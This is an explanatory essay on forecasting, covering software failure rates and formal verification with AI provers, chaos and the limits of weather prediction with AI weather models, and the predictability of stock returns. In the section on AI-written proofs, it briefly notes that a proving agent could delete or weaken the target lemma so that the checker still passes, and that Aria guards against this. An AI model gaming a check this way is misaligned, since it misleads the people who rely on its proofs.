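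Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil airliners, a figure that excludes software faults. Such a strict limit is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for an observer with no earlier opinion about the program. After t hours without a failure, the program's chance of lasting at least another s hours is t/(t + s). A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer can justify a higher estimate only with strong evidence from another source.

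Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that show up most often disappear first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the total testing time up to the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average wait for the next failure. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times the estimated wait at that point. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the failure-free record has to start again.

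Redundancy protects against broken chips but does much less against bugs, because identical copies of a program share them. Even separately written versions tend to fail together. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others to handle correctly, so several programmers make mistakes on them.

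### Proof instead of testing

A mathematical proof can cover all the inputs at once. The fix for the Java bug was to calculate the middle as low + (high − low)/2. Because 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the difference high − low is between 0 and high, so the subtraction cannot overflow. Adding half of that difference to low gives at most high, so the addition cannot overflow either. This argument covers about 2 × 10¹⁸ pairs of values without running the program on any of them.

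Engineers who use *formal verification* state what a program should do as a mathematical specification and prove that the code meets it. They write the proof in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), where a small program called the kernel checks each step. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because someone has to find a proof for one particular program, and the kernel only has to check it.

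Two projects showed that people could prove how realistic software would behave. In 2009, researchers proved that the C code of the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, does only what its specification permits, whatever calls other programs make to it. This rules out crashes and memory overflows in the verified code. The work took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for some 10,000 lines of C. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program should. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with random programs and reported in 2011 that they had found bugs in every one, but in CompCert only in parts without a proof.

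A program that has been proved correct can still fail if the proof's assumptions are false. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* (1986) presented a binary search with a proof of correctness and the same flaw as Java's. His proof treated low and high as ordinary whole numbers, which never overflow. Proofs about software also assume that the chip computes correctly, which a small share of chips do not. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. In 1993 they knew of no practical problem for which proof gave nearly complete assurance. seL4 and CompCert have since come much closer, but their formal descriptions may still differ from reality.

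### AI-written proofs

Verified software was long rare because proofs were expensive. In May 2026, Yao's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, still described it as too expensive for most production use, but AI had already begun to change this. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, list eight earlier automatic provers for Coq, dating from 2019 to 2026, that proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their tests.

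Aria, an automated prover for Coq, uses Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.7. It gives the agent one lemma (an intermediate theorem) at a time and lets it choose its approach. If Coq's proof checker rejects the proof, Aria returns the error and the agent tries again, up to 30 times. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for verifying programs whose threads share memory, in about 380 hours of computing. It averaged just over five minutes per lemma and proved 79% at the first attempt. Experts can need hours or days for a single hard Iris lemma. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of Rust's standard libraries.

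Published proofs of the Iris lemmas already existed, so the model's training data may have included them. Kan and colleagues therefore tested Aria on 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean. Aria proved them all, but Coq versions already existed. *RAIN* (2026) provides a cleaner test, reporting a success rate above 90% on a repository that appeared after the model's release.

Verification must also check what the agent has proved. An agent that can edit the whole file may delete or weaken the target lemma, and the kernel will still accept the file. Aria separately checks that the original statement is still there.

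Cost has become a more useful measure of AI provers than success rate. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals with AI would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, based on one prover's average of $12.60 per problem. This assumes that the prover would succeed on every goal. The original work took 20 person-years, which would cost about $4 million at $200,000 per person-year, but it included more than writing proofs. Prices are still falling. In October 2026 *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reported the best success rate on each of five benchmarks, at up to 30.9% lower cost than the strongest rival.

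Software is also easier to change when proofs take less work. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, counts maintenance among the biggest burdens of formal proof, because a small change to a data type can break many proofs at once.

In formally verified software, the specification is now weaker than the proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how a supervised AI agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software and an automatic prover confirmed 49,280 separate conditions on the code. Supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying such code by hand, but the proofs missed several critical defects. Philipp explains that a proof cannot certify that the specification matches the published standard, that the algorithm is secure, or that the program leaks nothing through side channels, such as the time it takes to run. People still have to judge these things, and a talk abstract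 for the Topos Institute's *APAS-VERUS* (2026) describes the time needed to review code and proofs as the new bottleneck.

### Forecasting the making of software

Building software is much less predictable than running it. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects for *Harvard Business Review* in 2011 and found an average cost overrun of 27%. But one in six projects overran its budget by 200% on average and its schedule by almost 70%. Those figures imply that the other projects came in slightly under budget on average, so the main difficulty is predicting which projects will overrun badly.

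Shore (2026) writes in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, from experience as a consultant, that teams are nearly always over-optimistic and that nobody has an objective measure of how fast a team works. Copying existing software takes almost no effort, so the software that still has to be written is usually new in some way, and planners lack close precedents for it.

Developers also misjudge their own speed. In early 2025 the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers expected AI tools to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, as *Vibe Coding* (2026) recounts, they believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Outside experts' forecasts were further off. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that economists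 had forecast a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. Developers can also underestimate the gain. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot on one short, standard task, they finished 56% faster and estimated their gain at about 35%.

Those trials used tools that are now old. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first study were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason.

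Self-reported gains are now much higher. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR expected this difference, because people use AI for extra tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. Respondents also put their gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's first trial measured a slowdown among other people at about that time. METR's own staff, who knew of that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

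Software delivery has not sped up as much as coding. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study in which developers using AI tools wrote much more code, but their software releases did not keep pace. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms to trace part of a similar gap to code review. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A delivery date forecast from coding speed alone will therefore be too early.

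## Weather: how small errors grow

A physics-based weather forecast is also the output of a program. The program divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km across in the best global models. It starts from an estimate of the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each box, uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate the state a few minutes later, and repeats this step until it reaches next week. On a controlled machine, the same starting numbers give the same forecast every time. The forecast still goes wrong, partly because the program simplifies the physics and partly because the starting numbers never quite match the real atmosphere. That mismatch would grow even if the physics were perfect.

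### Lorenz's three equations

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, accidentally discovered how small errors grow while running a simplified weather model with 12 variables. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) recounts that he wanted a closer look at part of an old run, so he typed in numbers from its printout. The printout showed only three decimal places, fewer than the computer used. An hour later, the computer had simulated about two months, and the new weather looked nothing like the old. The differences had started in the last decimal place and doubled about every four simulated days.

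Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced the problem to three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X is the strength of the circulation, and its sign gives the direction. Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid. Z measures how far the change of temperature with height departs from a straight line. The constant σ describes the fluid, b describes the shape of the flow, and r measures how strongly the fluid is heated. With Lorenz's values of σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28, the circulation reverses direction at irregular intervals and never repeats itself. The equations contain no random term, so the system is deterministic.

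Lorenz also showed that some small differences between states of the fluid must grow, because the fluid doesn't keep repeating itself. Its state stays within fixed bounds, so it eventually comes back very close to an earlier state. If nearby states always stayed close, almost the same events would follow as the first time, and the fluid would keep repeating itself.

He noticed that the height of each peak in Z almost determines the height of the next, and he simplified this into a rule for numbers between 0 and 1. The rule doubles a number and, if the number was above ½, subtracts the result from 2. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.4, then 0.8, and keeps alternating between the two. Starting from 0.201, it gives 0.402, 0.804, 0.392, 0.784, 0.432, 0.864, 0.272, 0.544 and 0.912. The difference between the two sequences doubles at each step, growing from 0.001 to 0.512 by the ninth.

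### A forecast horizon without a limit

In a chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially on average. If the error at the start is δ₀, then after a time t it is about

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt),

where λ is the largest *Lyapunov exponent* of the system. According to *Emergence of Chaos in the Tropical Atmosphere* (2026), a system of M equations has M such exponents, and they describe how infinitesimally small errors diverge. Lorenz's three equations have one positive exponent, one that is zero and one that is negative, because the flow stretches errors in one direction while squeezing them in another. The positive exponent soon dominates, since almost any error has some component in the direction that stretches. The error doubles every ln 2/λ.

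If a forecaster can tolerate an error of up to Δ, solving for the time at which the error reaches Δ gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

Suppose errors double every day, so λ is about 0.69 per day. If a forecaster knows the wind speed to within 0.5 metres per second and can use the forecast until the error reaches 8 metres per second, the error can double four times, which takes four days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would allow about ten more doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and extend the horizon to 14 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add ten more days. Each extra day requires doubling the precision, but the formula sets no upper limit on the horizon.

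### Lorenz's argument for a limit

The three equations describe a single pattern of circulation, but the atmosphere has motions of every size, from cyclones a thousand kilometres across to gusts around a building. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that this makes forecasting much harder. Errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones and spread to larger motions, so an unnoticed eddy disturbs a cloud, which later disturbs a storm system. He proposed that two almost identical states would become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

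Suppose that the largest weather patterns stay predictable for five days after errors have spoiled the patterns half their size. Suppose also that each halving of size cuts this delay by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. The delays then add up to

5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.25 + 0.8 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 13.5 days.

A forecaster who can observe the three largest scales perfectly can predict the weather about 10.1 days ahead. Observing the next three scales as well, down to 1/32 of the largest size, raises this to 12.7 days. Perfect observation of everything smaller would add less than a day.

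The factor of 2^(2/3) comes from Andrey Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence, in which the speed of an eddy is proportional to the cube root of its size. The time an eddy takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed, so that time is proportional to its size to the power 2/3. An eddy becomes unpredictable in roughly the time it takes to turn over.

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, argues that people have long confused Lorenz's 1969 result with his 1963 one. In the three-equation model from 1963, a forecaster can reach any horizon by making the initial error small enough, whereas in the 1969 argument the horizon has a finite limit unless the error is exactly zero. Lorenz's 1972 talk, which asked whether a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, was about the 1969 argument, although popular accounts usually illustrate it with the 1963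 equations. Palmer therefore calls the finite limit the "real" butterfly effect. A system with such a limit is an extreme case of one that is deterministic but unpredictable, because even a forecaster with almost perfect information could not see past the limit.

Nobody had rigorously derived the limit from the equations of fluid motion when Palmer wrote. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's calculation is that he combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a distribution of energy among sizes that belongs to a different kind of turbulence. In true two-dimensional flow, small eddies are so weak that they turn over no faster than large ones. Each halving of size would then add the same number of days, and the limit would disappear. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) goes further, using two-dimensional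 equations to argue that interactions between scales can make the largest motions more predictable.

The energy of atmospheric motions drops steeply as their size decreases to about 400 km, as in two-dimensional flow, and more gently at smaller sizes, as Lorenz assumed. The case for a limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted therefore depends largely on the smaller motions, which include thunderstorms.

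### Where the two weeks come from

Lorenz's general argument guarantees that predictability will decay but not how quickly (Lorenz, 1975), and most estimates came from running models from slightly different starting states (Lorenz, 1982). The two-week figure goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early global model (Vonich and Hakim, 2026, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*). Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Predictability and Prediction*, compare the two-week limit to Moore's law, the observation that transistor counts on chips double about every two years. In their view, the limit is a reasonable extrapolation from the models of the 1960s and should be treated as a hypothesis.

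Later models have given similar or somewhat longer limits. One study found that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In models fine enough to simulate storm clouds, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

In *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, slides for a workshop at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Craig and Selz estimate that ECMWF's forecasts of large-scale weather are useful for about 7 days. A perfect model would extend that to 8.5 days with today's initial errors, and to about 13 days with much smaller ones. Most of the possible gain would therefore come from a better estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. Once initial errors were about a tenth of their current size, further cuts would add almost nothing.

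Today's starting errors are still too large for the butterfly effect to matter much in ordinary forecasts. They already affect large weather systems directly, so they can grow there without smaller errors spreading upwards first. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found the same in simulations of two winter storms, where the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths.

### Testing AI models with tiny errors

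Most AI weather models use a neural network instead of solving the equations of motion. Engineers train the network on about 40 years of past weather, reconstructed from observations with the help of a physics model, to predict the atmosphere's state 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state. The network makes longer forecasts by using its own output as the next input. These models match or beat physics models on many measures of accuracy, so researchers have asked whether they also reproduce the growth of very small errors.

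Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran six AI models and a German physics model, ICON, from five slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021. They chose that date for its strong thunderstorms over North America. The five starting states differed by only 0.1% of the normal uncertainty in a forecast's starting point. They tracked the errors by measuring the variance of the wind among the five runs at a height of about 9 km.

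In the finest ICON run, with boxes 2.5 km across, this variance grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, doubling every 43 minutes on average. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical difference in wind grew about 300-fold. The growth began in areas of heavy rain, spread outwards through waves and the air flowing from cloud tops, and then reached the large weather systems. After about two days, the variance was doubling roughly once a day. Coarser versions of ICON, which represent storm clouds with simplified formulas, showed the same pattern, but the variance grew somewhat more slowly at the start.

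No AI model reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, two purely data-driven models, showed only the slow growth that large errors produce. When Selz and Craig reduced the starting error, these two models' forecast horizons grew by a fixed number of days with each reduction, as in the formula for 1963-style chaos, and showed no sign of a limit. ICON's horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

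Some of the other AI models showed fast early growth, but the differences were spread evenly over the globe instead of concentrated where it rained. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the models on an ordinary processor (CPU) instead of a GPU. They attribute the growth mainly to the GPU runs' less precise arithmetic, whose rounding errors were larger than the differences under study. This rounding makes no practical difference to a normal weather forecast, because the errors in the starting state are far larger. Similar rounding errors also change a language model's text at temperature zero.

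Selz and Craig ran their finest ICON simulation for only one date because it needed so much computing, though their results are global averages over many kinds of weather. They suspect that the network misjudges how very small errors grow because of its training data. It was trained on reconstructions of past weather, which contain errors of the normal size, so it had no examples of how a difference a thousand times smaller would develop.

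Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give the more specific explanation that the training data leave out small, fast motions. They tested it on a toy atmosphere, also devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 identically designed networks on data with different amounts of detail. When a network was trained on every variable at every time step, its errors grew rapidly, as in the true system. When a network was trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, its errors grew more slowly because it had learned the average effect of the fast variables without simulating them. Its forecasts of the slow variables were also about seven times more accurate.

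A similar trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has four versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the 1-hour version, in which small errors did grow quickly, gave them for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less controlled than the toy experiment because the 1-hour version needs 24 times as many steps to reach the same day, so it has more chances to add its own errors. Pangu's designers also meant it only for filling the gaps between longer steps.

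Hassanzadeh and colleagues stress that the AI models are still chaotic in the 1963 sense. A model can be sensitive to small changes in its starting state without having a finite limit on how far ahead it can forecast, which may explain an apparent disagreement with Leung (2026). In *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, Leung found that Pangu's forecast track for Typhoon Khanun, which zigzagged across the western Pacific in 2023, can be sensitive to such changes.

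### Skill at 33 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to challenge the two-week limit. They searched for starting conditions that would have produced better forecasts. For each set of starting conditions, they ran the model forward, compared the result with the weather that followed, and calculated how changing each starting number would affect the error. They then adjusted the numbers slightly and repeated the process hundreds of times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones.

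They optimised the starting conditions for 732 forecasts, which began at midnight and noon on every day of 2020. At ten days, the average squared error was 86% lower than in forecasts from the standard starting conditions, and it fell by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starts, they used more precise arithmetic and optimised over 32 days. The match between these forecasts and the real large-scale pressure pattern remained statistically significant until day 33 and stayed above the usual threshold for a useful forecast until day 27.5.

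Vonich and Hakim conclude that the large-scale atmosphere is probably predictable for at least this long, and that small-scale errors may affect it only weakly. Several of their checks support these conclusions. The changes to the starting conditions were about as large as the normal uncertainty in them. Weather-balloon measurements suggest that the standard reconstruction underestimates the tropical circulation, and on average the changes strengthened it. Twelve cases using a different reconstruction gave similar results.

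The main difficulty is that the search used the outcome. Lorenz's doubling rule can produce any sequence of values above and below ½, including one copied from coin tosses, because each toss settles one more binary digit of the starting number. That number can be worked out only after the tosses, which nobody could have forecast. GraphCast is far more constrained, but the experiment showed some of the same behaviour. Vonich and Hakim needed finer and finer adjustments to optimise over longer periods, and they could not go past 14 days until they switched from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic.

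The search could also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the improved starting conditions to Pangu-Weather. If the changes had only corrected mistakes about the real atmosphere, another good model should have benefited about as much. Pangu's gain was largest at day 4, when its error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Their earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models, but the larger sample did not. Pangu was at some disadvantage, because it accepts only one of GraphCast's two starting times, takes no vertical wind as input, and uses a finer grid. Even so, much of the improvement appears to be specific to GraphCast.

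GraphCast is a poor test of the 1969 argument because it does not simulate the small motions that are supposed to set the limit. Vonich and Hakim also define predictability as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. That differs from how far ahead someone could forecast, and they say they cannot yet find the adjusted starting conditions in real time. Running those conditions in a physics model that simulates storms would be a better test. Until someone does, the 21% is the more relevant figure for the atmosphere, and the 33 days mostly describes GraphCast.

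### Ensembles

Forecasters handle uncertainty about the starting state by running many forecasts, an approach called ensemble forecasting. ECMWF's ensemble has 50 members, each with slightly different starting conditions that fit the observations about equally well. Since 1999, modellers have also added random variation to the formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation. If it rains in London on Saturday in 15 of the 50 runs, the forecast is a 30% chance of rain. Forecasters can check such probabilities against thousands of past cases, which helps explain why the forecasts are so well calibrated.

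The ensemble also shows how predictable the weather is on a particular day. Palmer illustrates this with the 1963 equations. From some starting points, a small ring of possible states hardly grows, while from others it stretches until half of it circulates one way and half the other. The atmosphere's predictability varies in the same way, so the 50 runs may give similar forecasts for next weekend in one week and very different ones in another.

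Probabilities let people act before they are certain. Suppose sending supplies ahead of a flood costs a relief agency $1 million and saves it $5 million if the flood happens. Sending them saves money on average whenever the chance of a flood is above 20%. Palmer describes agencies that set such thresholds in advance and send food, medicine and shelter when the ensemble's forecast probability exceeds them. In the past, agencies usually waited until disaster struck because single forecasts were too unreliable.

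Averaging the members of an ensemble forecast keeps what they share and removes details on which they disagree. Some ensemble forecasts show detectable skill up to about 23 days ahead. Eventually the members differ from each other as much as the weather on the same date differs from year to year, and the ensemble is then no better than the historical average.

AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics models, so large ensembles take much less computing. But making an ensemble by slightly changing the starting conditions works poorly for a model built to give a single forecast. Three ways of doing this with Pangu all underestimated the uncertainty. Newer models such as GenCast add random noise to produce different forecasts from the same starting state. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four such models with ECMWF's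 ensemble and found that the spread among their forecasts grew realistically in patterns thousands of kilometres wide, but not in small ones. The evidence on small patterns comes mainly from NeuralGCM-ENS, because the other three models started with nearly the maximum possible spread at about 400 km, which left little room for growth.

### Why climate is easier to project than weather

Climate is the statistics of weather over many years. Scientists can project it decades ahead even though they cannot forecast next month's weather, because the two predictions depend on different information. Lorenz noted in 1963 that the statistics of turbulent flow often behave regularly even though its details do not.

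In his equations, when r is 28, nobody can predict which way the fluid will be circulating far in the future. But if someone turns the heating down until r is below 1, the fluid will come to rest, whatever it was doing before. With r somewhat above 1, it settles into a steady circulation. A forecaster can therefore work out the effect of a change in heating without knowing the starting state. In the climate, greenhouse gases and sunlight play a similar role to r.

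Averaging helps too, as it does with coin tosses. Suppose that July days in a town average 20°C, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and that temperatures at least five days apart are unrelated. The 930 days in thirty Julys then count as about 186 independent ones, so chance moves the 30-year average by only about 4 ÷ √186 ≈ 0.3 degrees. A warming of 2 degrees would stand out clearly in the average, while the forecast for any one July day would remain uncertain by about 4 degrees. Real years differ from each other more than this calculation allows, so the true margin of error is somewhat wider.

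Climate projections have other sources of error, including unknown future emissions. Many climate models still use fixed formulas for unresolved processes, which Palmer thinks contributes to their long-term errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that AI models of the climate may have a similar problem, because modellers usually train them on heavily averaged data. In simple tests, networks that lacked some of the variables failed to reproduce the system's response to an outside change, which a climate projection has to predict correctly.

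Slowly changing parts of the system, such as the temperature of the tropical Pacific, make some things predictable between two weeks and a year ahead. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that no model can give a skilful single forecast of day-to-day weather patterns past the horizon set by the Lyapunov exponents, but that slower variations allow useful skill past 14 days for certain variables and regions. Shen and colleagues cite a study that put the limit for Indian monsoon rainfall at about 22 days. In another study, the correlation between the predicted and observed slow swings of the monsoon between wet and dry spells stayed above 0.5 over 46 days.

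### How good forecasts are in 2026

Forecasts have improved steadily. According to Craig and Selz, ECMWF's forecasts met a strict standard of accuracy for 1.1 days longer in 2018 than in 2002. Rerunning old forecasts with a single fixed model gave a gain of 0.3 days over the same period, which suggests that better observations account for about a quarter of the improvement. The rest came from better models and better use of the observations.

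The best AI models have since beaten leading physics models on common measures of accuracy for up to ten days ahead, and Craig and Selz think AI models have already closed much of the gap to a perfect model. Part of their advantage on some scores comes from smoother forecasts. Training that penalises squared error favours forecasts close to the average of the possible outcomes, so AI models that produce a single forecast tend to place weather systems well but understate the strongest winds and heaviest rain. Models such as GenCast, which draw samples instead of averaging, blur much less.

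Hurricane tracks depend largely on the surrounding large-scale winds, which AI models forecast well. Google DeepMind's model forecast storm tracks notably well in the 2025 Atlantic season, though one season is a small sample. Selz and Craig see no sign that AI models' lack of a butterfly effect harms their ordinary forecasts, but they think it could matter when a tropical cyclone moves into the middle latitudes.

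The storms that matter most may also be unlike any in the training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite several studies in which AI models failed to forecast unprecedented extremes, including a 2026 comparison in which physics models did better on record-breaking events. They ask whether the missing small-scale physics is part of the reason. But AI models sometimes forecast a local record, such as the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024, by drawing on similar events elsewhere in the world.

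## Markets: prices that absorb the forecast

Share prices respond to forecasts, whereas a hurricane follows the same path whether or not anyone has forecast it. This response makes market returns hard to predict, independently of the growth of small errors.

### Why only news is left

Suppose everyone knows that a share will be worth $110 tomorrow. If it costs $100 today, anyone can make 10% overnight by buying it, so buyers bid the price up until it is almost $110. A day's interest accounts for the small gap. Tomorrow's price is still predictable, but the overnight return is now close to zero, so the forecast no longer makes anyone money.

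Usually the value is uncertain. If investors think the share is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110 tomorrow, it trades near $100 today and then moves by $10 in a direction nobody can foresee. The economist Paul Samuelson proved a general version of this in 1965. Suppose that the price P(t) always equals the best forecast of the share's eventual value V, given everything known at time t:

P(t) = E[V | information at t].

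Tomorrow's price will be tomorrow's best forecast of V. Today's best guess at that forecast is simply today's forecast, because anyone who expected to raise their estimate tomorrow would have reason to raise it now. So

E[P(t+1) | information at t] = P(t),

and the average price change, given what investors already know, is zero. Prices move only when investors learn something they did not expect. The proof leaves out interest and risk. Real share prices drift upwards over the years because investors want payment for both, so the argument applies to returns above that drift.

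Even tomorrow's news is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what investors already expect. In *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, Bell, Haghani and White (2026) describe giving 120 finance-trained adults $50 each and the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day before publication, with market moves blacked out. The players could bet on or against US shares and government bonds, and they called the direction correctly only slightly more than half the time. A headline about falling unemployment, for example, is good for shares only if investors had expected worse, and even then it may make them expect higher interest rates.

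Individual shares behave the same way. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) describes how a share often falls after clearly good news, or drifts down for weeks after upbeat coverage. If traders bought on the rumour, the price had already risen by the time the story appeared.

### Why some predictability survives

In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices already contained all the available information, nobody would pay to gather it, and then the information could not get into prices.

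Suppose it costs $50,000 to study a company properly. A fund that trades $10 million of the company's shares recovers that cost only if its research reveals that the price is wrong by at least 0.5%. When the errors are smaller, funds stop doing the research, and the price drifts from the share's value until research is profitable again. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument therefore suggests that some predictability will always remain, but that it will be small, expensive to find and temporary.

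It also implies that prices should stay more predictable where information or trading costs more. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, found this pattern. They asked GPT-4 whether headlines about 4,123 US companies were good, bad or neutral for the share price, using only headlines from after the model's training data ended. Portfolios built on its judgements got the direction of the immediate price reaction right on about 90% of days. Nobody could have traded on that, because prices had moved before an order could go through. But prices tended to drift in the same direction for another day or two, most strongly for small companies and after bad news, which traders can profit from only by borrowing shares and selling them.

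For decades, stock prices have shown a similar drift after earnings reports. CFA Institute's *Can Generative AI Disrupt Post-Earnings Announcement Drift (PEAD)?* (2025) calls it one of the most persistent anomalies. The drift contradicts the semi-strong form of the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices immediately reflect all public information.

### How much is left, and what it is worth

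The best published forecasts of next month's return on the whole US market have an out-of-sample R² of about 1% to 2%. In 2020, Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu reported 1.8% for their best neural network, and about 0.4% for the returns of individual shares.

An R² of 1% is easier to picture as a hit rate. Suppose that the forecast and the return both follow bell curves, are jointly normal, and have a correlation of ρ. Measure each from its own average. The chance that they fall on the same side is

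hit rate = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

For the best possible forecast, R² equals ρ², so an R² of 1% means ρ = 0.1. Since arcsin(0.1) is about 0.1002, the hit rate is 0.5 + 0.032, or about 53%. With an R² of 2% it is about 54.5%. These figures are approximate because real returns have more extreme months than a bell curve implies. They are hit rates for predicting whether a month will be better or worse than average. Someone who always predicts a rise will be right about whether the market rises or falls more than 53% of the time, because it rises in about three months out of five.

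A forecaster who is right 53% of the time can make money by betting often. With equal stakes on independent even-money bets, the forecaster has about a 70% chance of being ahead after 100 bets and a 97% chance after 1,000. Someone who forecasts the whole market once a month makes 12 bets a year. Someone who ranks thousands of shares makes many more, although those bets are not fully independent because the shares' returns are partly related. This may be one reason Barendse and Cheng found the same forecasts useful for picking shares but not for timing the market.

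Varying the size of the bet also helps. If the market's annual Sharpe ratio (its return relative to its risk) is 0.4, an investor whose forecasts have a genuine monthly R² of 1% could raise the ratio to about 0.52, before trading costs, by holding more when the forecast is high and less when it is low.

At the usual standard of evidence, it typically takes about 940 monthly forecasts, or nearly 80 years, to distinguish a forecaster who is right 53% of the time from one who is guessing, and the market will have changed by then.

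Larger models don't seem to avoid the problem. Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou reported that forecasts of the market keep improving as a model gains far more parameters than it has months of data. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* tested such models with up to 12,000 parameters, trained on as little as 12 months. Their error peaked when the number of parameters equalled the number of months, then fell as the models grew, but never below the error of the historical average. If the predictors carry no signal, the best-tuned version of the model shrinks every coefficient to zero and forecasts the average. The paper attributes the earlier apparent success at timing the market to forecasts that happened to follow the historical average. Other researchers believe that markets are more predictable than current models show.

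### Volatility is easier to forecast

Violent days tend to follow violent days, so forecasters can predict the size of market moves much better than their direction. In the 1990s the bank J.P. Morgan popularised a simple rule for doing this:

tomorrow's variance = 0.94 × today's forecast variance + 0.06 × today's return squared.

If the forecast standard deviation was 1% a day and the share then falls by 5%, the new variance is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44. The forecast standard deviation for the next day is the square root of that, 1.56%, which is more than 50% higher. Better models, which use price changes measured every few minutes, often account for about half of the variation in the daily volatility of large share indexes.

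Traders don't remove this pattern, because they can't tell from a forecast of large moves whether to buy or sell the share. They can bet on volatility itself by trading options, contracts whose value rises when large moves become more likely. Their trades make option prices reflect the forecast, so it is hard to profit from, but the volatility stays predictable.

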